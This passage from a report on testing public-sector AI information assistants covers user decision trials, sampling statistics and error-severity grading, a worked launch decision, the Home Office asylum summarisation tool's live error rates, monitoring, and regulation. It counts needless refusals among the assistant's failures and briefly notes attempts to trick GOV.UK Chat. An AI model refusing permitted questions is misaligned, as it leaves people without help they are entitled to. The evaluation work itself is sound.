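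2. **Agree on the right decision.** Specialists settle this before anyone takes part. They also decide how to count "I'd ring the helpline", which is safe but adds to the queue.
3. **Recruit people like the service's users.** Several of the experiments above used Prolific, an online panel whose members are probably more comfortable with chatbots than many people who ring a benefits office. The team assigns some participants at random to the help they would normally use.
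4. **Ask what they would do next, and why.** Satisfaction is a poor substitute, since people can be pleased with a wrong answer. The reason helps to identify people who guessed correctly.
5. **Read the conversations.** Graders mark whether the person gave the deciding fact and whether the assistant's answer was right, as well as the final decision.

Timed tasks like those in GOV.UK Chat's web pilot can also test users' decisions if graders record what each person decides. Suppose 200 people try the version in which the husband earns £3,000, so the right decision is not to apply.

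| What happened in the conversation | People | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Person mentioned the husband's income; right answer | 110 | 95 |
| Person mentioned it; wrong answer | 10 | 2 |
| Person left it out; assistant explained the household rule | 50 | 30 |
| Person left it out; assistant ignored the household rule | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 130 |

The assistant gave 160 good answers (80%), but only 130 people (65%) decided correctly. Of the 70 wrong decisions, 35 followed a good answer, so a perfectly accurate assistant might not have prevented those 35. In the largest group of failures, 27 people left out the husband's income and got an answer that ignored it. Developers could reduce these failures by having the assistant ask about it. A plainer sentence, such as "Add your husband's pay to your pension," might help the 20 people who read the household rule and still decided wrongly.

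Wrongly deciding not to apply usually harms a person more than applying and being refused, so graders should report the two errors separately, as Bean and colleagues did for people who chose too much or too little care.

If the assistant is accurate, a test of this size will contain too few wrong answers to show whether people notice them. The team can plant wrong answers, as Gosciak and colleagues did, and compare versions with different warnings or links. It must tell every participant the correct rule before they leave, because the rule may apply to some of them.

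## What test results can prove, and how they become a launch decision

When testing ends, a team may have grades for a thousand answers and must decide whether to launch a service that will give a hundred thousand a year. How well the graded answers represent the rest depends on how the testers chose them and whether real users ask similar questions.

### How far chance can move a score

GDS reports 90% accuracy for GOV.UK Chat but does not state which answers it used to calculate the figure. Suppose it used the 1,338 answers that reviewers graded in the app pilot. Another 1,338 questions would probably have given a slightly different score, even with the same assistant and graders. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for this variation, would be about 88.3% to 91.5%. With 200 answers, it would be about 85% to 93%. To halve the width of an interval, a team needs roughly four times as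 many answers.

The interval reflects only chance variation in which questions were asked. A lenient judge or outdated reference answers would change the score without widening the interval. The calculation also treats the answers as independent, which is doubtful here because the 641 people in the app pilot each asked roughly four questions, and someone who phrases things unusually may get several poor answers.

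Repeating and rewording questions can make a test score look more precise than it is. Asking 200 questions in four wordings, four times each, produces 3,200 answers, but an assistant that has misread a rule may get all 16 answers to a question about it wrong. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ (rho) measures how alike those answers are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always pass or fail together. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,200 answers contain as much information as answers to about 376 separate questions (3,200 ÷ 8.5), and the margin of error around a score of 90% is 3 percentage points instead of 1. A team that wants a more precise score therefore needs new questions rather than more rewordings.

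### What a test with no critical errors leaves open

Suppose testers ask 300 separate questions and find no critical errors, meaning errors that lead someone to break the law or cause a large or permanent loss. If the true rate were 1%, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none (0.99³⁰⁰). At the usual 95% confidence level, the result rules out rates above about 1%. When testers find no errors, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

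| Questions with no critical error | Highest rate still plausible | Critical errors at that rate in 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | 3.2% | 3,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The first row matches the size of the test that Alaska's court system gave its probate assistant. These rates are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. GOV.UK Chat blocked all 508 attempts to trick it, but by the same arithmetic its failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Even that limit assumes that future attackers will use similar tricks, and they are likely to try new ones.

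Most teams can't have specialists grade 3,000 answers on every topic, but they can concentrate on the dangerous topics. Suppose critical errors can arise only on topics that make up a tenth of questions. If specialists graded 3,000 answers on those topics and found no critical errors, that would limit the rate there to 0.1%, or 10 critical errors per 100,000 answers overall. With 3,000 answers spread across all topics, the same result would limit the overall rate only to 100 per 100,000. Concentrating the test works only if specialists have identified the dangerous topics correctly. For a few of the most serious questions, an editor can write the answer in advance and have the assistant display it word for word.

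### Finding a weak topic behind a good average

Suppose an assistant answers 95% of questions correctly on most topics but only 45% on one topic, which makes up a tenth of the questions people ask. Its overall accuracy is 90% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45), yet anyone who asks about the weak topic is more likely to get a wrong answer than a right one. If the team tests 200 questions in the proportions people ask them, only 20 will be on that topic, which may be too few to show how weak the assistant is there.

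The solution is to ask more questions on high-severity topics and then weight each topic's result by its expected share of use. Suppose the heating grant's rules also require people to report a rise in household income and to repay any grant they were not entitled to. The team takes the expected shares from helpline records and tests the assistant on 1,000 questions.

| Topic | Expected share of use | Questions tested | Correct |
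|---|---|---|---|
| Applying and payment dates | 50% | 300 | 285 (95%) |
| Who qualifies | 40% | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Reporting changes and repaying | 10% | 300 | 210 (70%) |

The assistant answered 855 of the 1,000 questions correctly, but 85.5% underestimates its accuracy in use because the test overrepresented its weakest topic. Weighting each topic's accuracy by its expected share of use gives 90.5% (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.70).

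The extra questions on reporting changes barely reduced the precision of the overall score. If the team had asked 500, 400 and 100 questions to match expected use, the margin of error around the overall score would still have been about 1.8 points, but the margin for the weakest topic would have been 9 points instead of 5.

### The heating-grant decision

Specialists grade the 145 failed answers by severity. For example, they grade an answer as a critical error if it tells a woman whose husband has started work that she does not need to report his pay.

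| Failure | Minor or moderate | Serious | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Claim the source does not support | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Omitted condition | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Outdated rule | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Another region's rule | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Verdict without a circumstance it depends on | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong conclusion from a rule correctly stated | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Needless refusal | 58 | 0 | 0 |
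| Total | 115 | 24 | 6 |

Inventions account for only 7 of the 145 failures and none of the critical ones. All six critical errors and 20 of the 24 serious ones concern reporting changes and repaying. The other four serious errors concern who qualifies.

The team set its limits before the test. The next table compares those limits with the results for the whole service and for a version that refers people to the helpline if they ask about reporting or repaying. All figures except the count of critical errors are adjusted for expected use.

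| Measure | Limit | All topics | Without reporting and repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 85% | 90.5% | 92.8% |
| Critical errors | None, in at least 300 questions per topic | 6 | 0 |
| Serious errors | At most 1% of answers | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Needless refusals | At most 5% of answers | 3.4% | 2.2% |

The team also agreed in advance what each result would lead to:

- **Launch** if every topic meets the limits and the confidence intervals for accuracy and serious errors stay within them too.
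- **Narrow the scope** if one topic fails and the assistant can recognise questions about it.
- **Run a supervised pilot** if the scores meet the limits but an interval extends past one.
- **Hold back** if the answers on who qualifies fail, since the assistant would be little use without them, or if it often fails to recognise questions on an excluded topic.

By these rules, the assistant cannot launch with every topic. The narrower version meets all four limits, but its error rate on questions about who qualifies is uncertain. The team found four serious errors in 400 of those answers, and the interval for that rate extends to about 2.5%. If the true rate were that high, serious errors would make up about 1.1% of the narrower service's answers, over the limit. The team therefore narrows the scope and runs a supervised pilot, in which reviewers read every answer within a day. If serious errors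 stay at 0.4%, about 1,500 answers should be enough to bring the whole interval below 1%.

Next, the team sets out its argument for the pilot in a table so that people outside the team can challenge it. Each row gives a claim, the evidence for it and an assumption that, if false, could make the evidence misleading.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Most answers will be right. | Weighted accuracy was 92.8%. | People will ask about each topic as often as helpline callers do. |
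| Critical errors will be rare. | Testers found none in 700 answers on the two open topics. | The testers' questions are as hard as real ones, and the graders recognise a critical error. |
| The assistant will refer excluded questions to the helpline. | It recognised 294 of 300 wordings. | Real users will not word these questions more obscurely than the testers did. |
| The answers will stay current. | In a change test, the assistant stopped giving the old limit within an hour. | An editor will update the page on the day the rule changes. |
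| Users will act correctly on the answers. | In a trial, they made the right decision more often than people who used the helpline. | The participants resemble the people who will use the service. |

The assumptions also help the team plan the pilot. Reviewers can count how often people ask about each topic, and they can look for excluded questions that the assistant answered anyway.

As an example of the third row, if people ask 100,000 questions a year, about 10,000 will concern reporting and repaying. If the assistant answers all of those, the test results suggest it will make about 200 critical errors a year (6 ÷ 300 × 10,000). If it refers 98% of them to the helpline, it will answer about 200 and make about four critical errors. The estimate of four may be too low, because oddly worded questions are harder both to identify as being on this topic and to answer correctly.

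### Three verdicts on the same results

People who favour measuring accuracy and releasing gradually would probably want to improve the answers on reporting and repaying before widening access. They might include the topic in a small pilot, because real questions would help developers find what is wrong. A pilot with 2,000 questions would include about 200 on that topic, and about four of the answers would contain critical errors if the rate matched the test. Including the topic is hard to justify unless reviewers can reach the four people affected in time.

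Someone comparing the assistant with existing help could not decide from these tables, because they don't include the helpline's answers. Suppose test calls show that advisers wrongly tell 4% of callers that they need not report a change. The assistant makes critical errors on 2% of these questions, so referring people to the helpline would double their risk. If advisers make that mistake on only 0.5% of calls, referring people would reduce it. Unanswered calls also matter, since someone who cannot get through may never report the change.

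If the most harmful errors should decide the launch, the assistant must stop answering questions about reporting and repaying, however good its average is. A strict supporter of this view might also reject the narrower version without those topics. The 300 answers about applying contained no critical error, but the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 500 critical errors in the 50,000 questions people would ask about applying each year. The team could test more questions or show that a wrong answer about a payment date can't do that much harm, though this would be harder to argue for application deadlines.

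The three views would therefore differ mainly over questions about reporting and repaying, which make up one in ten questions. The helpline's rate of critical errors on that topic could settle much of the disagreement, and a few hundred test calls would give a rough estimate.

### When live results are worse than the pilot

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has checked an AI tool called Asylum Case Summarisation both in a pilot and after its rollout. The tool condenses interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, for the caseworkers who decide asylum claims. It runs on the same kind of language model as information assistants and can also invent or omit facts, but it is not an information assistant itself because it does not answer questions.

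In the pilot, which ran in two phases in 2024, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). They found that 9% were inaccurate or missing information, and the Home Office removed those from the pilot.

The tool began rolling out to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, investigated for six months and published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* in October 2026. It reports that error rates have been higher in live samples than in the pilot. Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed the first assessment, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second assessment failed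 again. Those 30 are 15% of the full sample.

If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the 95% interval for the 22% is about 17% to 28%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The interval for the 15% is about 11% to 20%, which makes that comparison less certain because the pilot's 9% also has a margin of error.

A difference in marking may explain part of the gap. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) quotes the Home Office's rule that a live summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or below for consistency. The specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail it. The pilot counted missing information as a failure, so the live standard seems more lenient on omissions, though it may be stricter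 on usefulness. The published counts are incomplete. Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed, and the other 19 are unexplained.

Open Rights Group criticises the Home Office for checking only 203 summaries, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. That small share hardly affects the estimate of the failure rate, because a random sample of 203 gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points whether there are 7,000 cases or 70,000. But 203 summaries are too few to reveal rare, grave errors, and checking them does not protect the claimants whose summaries nobody checked.

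The removal of faulty summaries during the pilot matters more. The Home Office found that the tool had no apparent effect on the quality of decisions, but caseworkers in the pilot saw only summaries that specialists had approved. After the rollout, caseworkers received most summaries unscreened, so the finding may not apply to daily use. The heating-grant team would create the same problem if its reviewers corrected answers before users saw them. Doing so would protect participants but show little about how people manage with uncorrected answers.

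The Home Office had warned that its pilot was small, that it had chosen offices by availability, and that any rollout needed continuous monitoring. When asked about error rates in April 2026, just before the rollout, the minister Alex Norris gave Parliament the pilot's figure of 9%. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) records his answer and the Home Office's plans for further evaluations of the summary tool "in due course".

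The ministry's main defence is that caseworkers still make the decisions. They must read all the evidence first, and regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document, according to another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes the pilot saved per case came from time spent reviewing transcripts, which raises doubts about how closely caseworkers now read them. Reading a summary first may also help them find information in a transcript faster. Although errors are usually easiest to correct early on, the Home Office has declined an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration".

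Asylum Policy Search, the ministry's other tool, is closer to an information assistant, since caseworkers ask it about policy on claimants' countries of origin. In the pilot survey, 79% of the 39 respondents were confident that it represented the official policy notes accurately. There is no comparable figure from live use. In April the government said expert testing of the tool was continuing, but by August the new minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to Electronic Immigration Network. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent evaluation.

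A launch team should choose answers the same way in the pilot and in live use, and grade them against the same criteria, so that its own pilot and live results are comparable. It also needs to keep sampling after launch, because staff and users report few errors unprompted. The Home Office's inbox for problems with summaries received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth.

### Retesting and switching off

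A launch decision applies only to the version of the assistant the team tested and the people it expected to serve. These can change because of the team, a supplier or the public.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the same one | Every question, including the hidden ones, with experts grading a fresh sample |
| New instructions, search settings or safety checks | Every question, with particular attention to refusals |
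| A changed rule or page | Questions that depend on it, before and after the change |
| New kinds of users, or a new place to find the assistant | New questions from those users, with new weights and another trial of their decisions |
| No known change | A weekly sample of live answers, and the full set every few months |

GDS built GOV.UK Chat so that it can replace the underlying model as better ones appear. In March 2026, GDS planned to start testing ways to offer Chat across the GOV.UK website later in the year. Website visitors may ask different questions than people who chose to install the app, so the app's accuracy score might not apply to them.

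A change in what people ask can lower accuracy even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose the grant office writes to everyone about repayments, and questions about reporting and repaying rise from 10% of the total to 25%, while those about applying fall to 40% and those about who qualifies fall to 35%. The accuracy of the full heating-grant service would drop from 90.5% to 87%.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, covers effects on people and services rather than benchmark scores. It recommends quick evaluations during the first rollout and regular ones afterwards, with plans that can adapt when the system changes. It also suggests randomising when people get access. The grant office could open the assistant in a randomly chosen half of its districts in May and in the rest in August, then compare the two groups' failed applications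 and repayments for the months in between. This would provide much of the evidence needed to compare the assistant with existing help.

The team should decide before launch what would make it switch the assistant off. It could close a topic the same day it confirms one critical error. A single serious error is weak evidence that the error rate has changed, so the limit for serious errors needs to allow for chance. At a rate of 0.4%, a weekly sample of 200 answers from the narrower service should contain about one serious error. Four or more would appear by chance only about once in 18 months, so four is a reasonable limit for suspending the service. If the true rate rose to 2%, more than half of the weekly samples would reach that limit, and the first would usually do so within two weeks.

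Somebody on duty must have the authority to close a topic without waiting for a meeting. People who ask about it should then see the official page and the helpline's number, and helpline staff need to be told to expect more calls. The team also has to search its logs for others who received the same wrong answer and tell them if it can. The assistant should pass a test with new questions before the topic reopens.

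### What official rules require

In the United States, OMB, the White House's budget office, directed federal agencies in April 2025 to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect the public. These practices include testing before deployment, assessing a system's likely impact, monitoring it for harm and training staff, according to FedScoop. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. When FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress, some had complied, others had reclassified systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

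According to Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order*, a pilot may be exempt from the memo's practices if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency still follows the practices where feasible. An agency might also argue that an assistant that makes no official decisions is not high-impact. The memo covers federal agencies, so it would not have applied to a city chatbot such as MyCity's.

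The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* is guidance for government departments, but ignoring it may carry legal risk. Its principles include understanding AI's limitations and having the right assurance in place. The campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned lawyers to write *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which assessed the Home Office's tools against those principles. It concluded that the failure to follow the Playbook was likely to be unlawful, though a court might disagree.

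The EU's AI Act sets testing and accuracy duties for high-risk systems, but they do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits. An assistant that only explains the rules may fall outside it, although someone who believes a wrong answer about eligibility can lose as much money as someone who receives a wrong decision.
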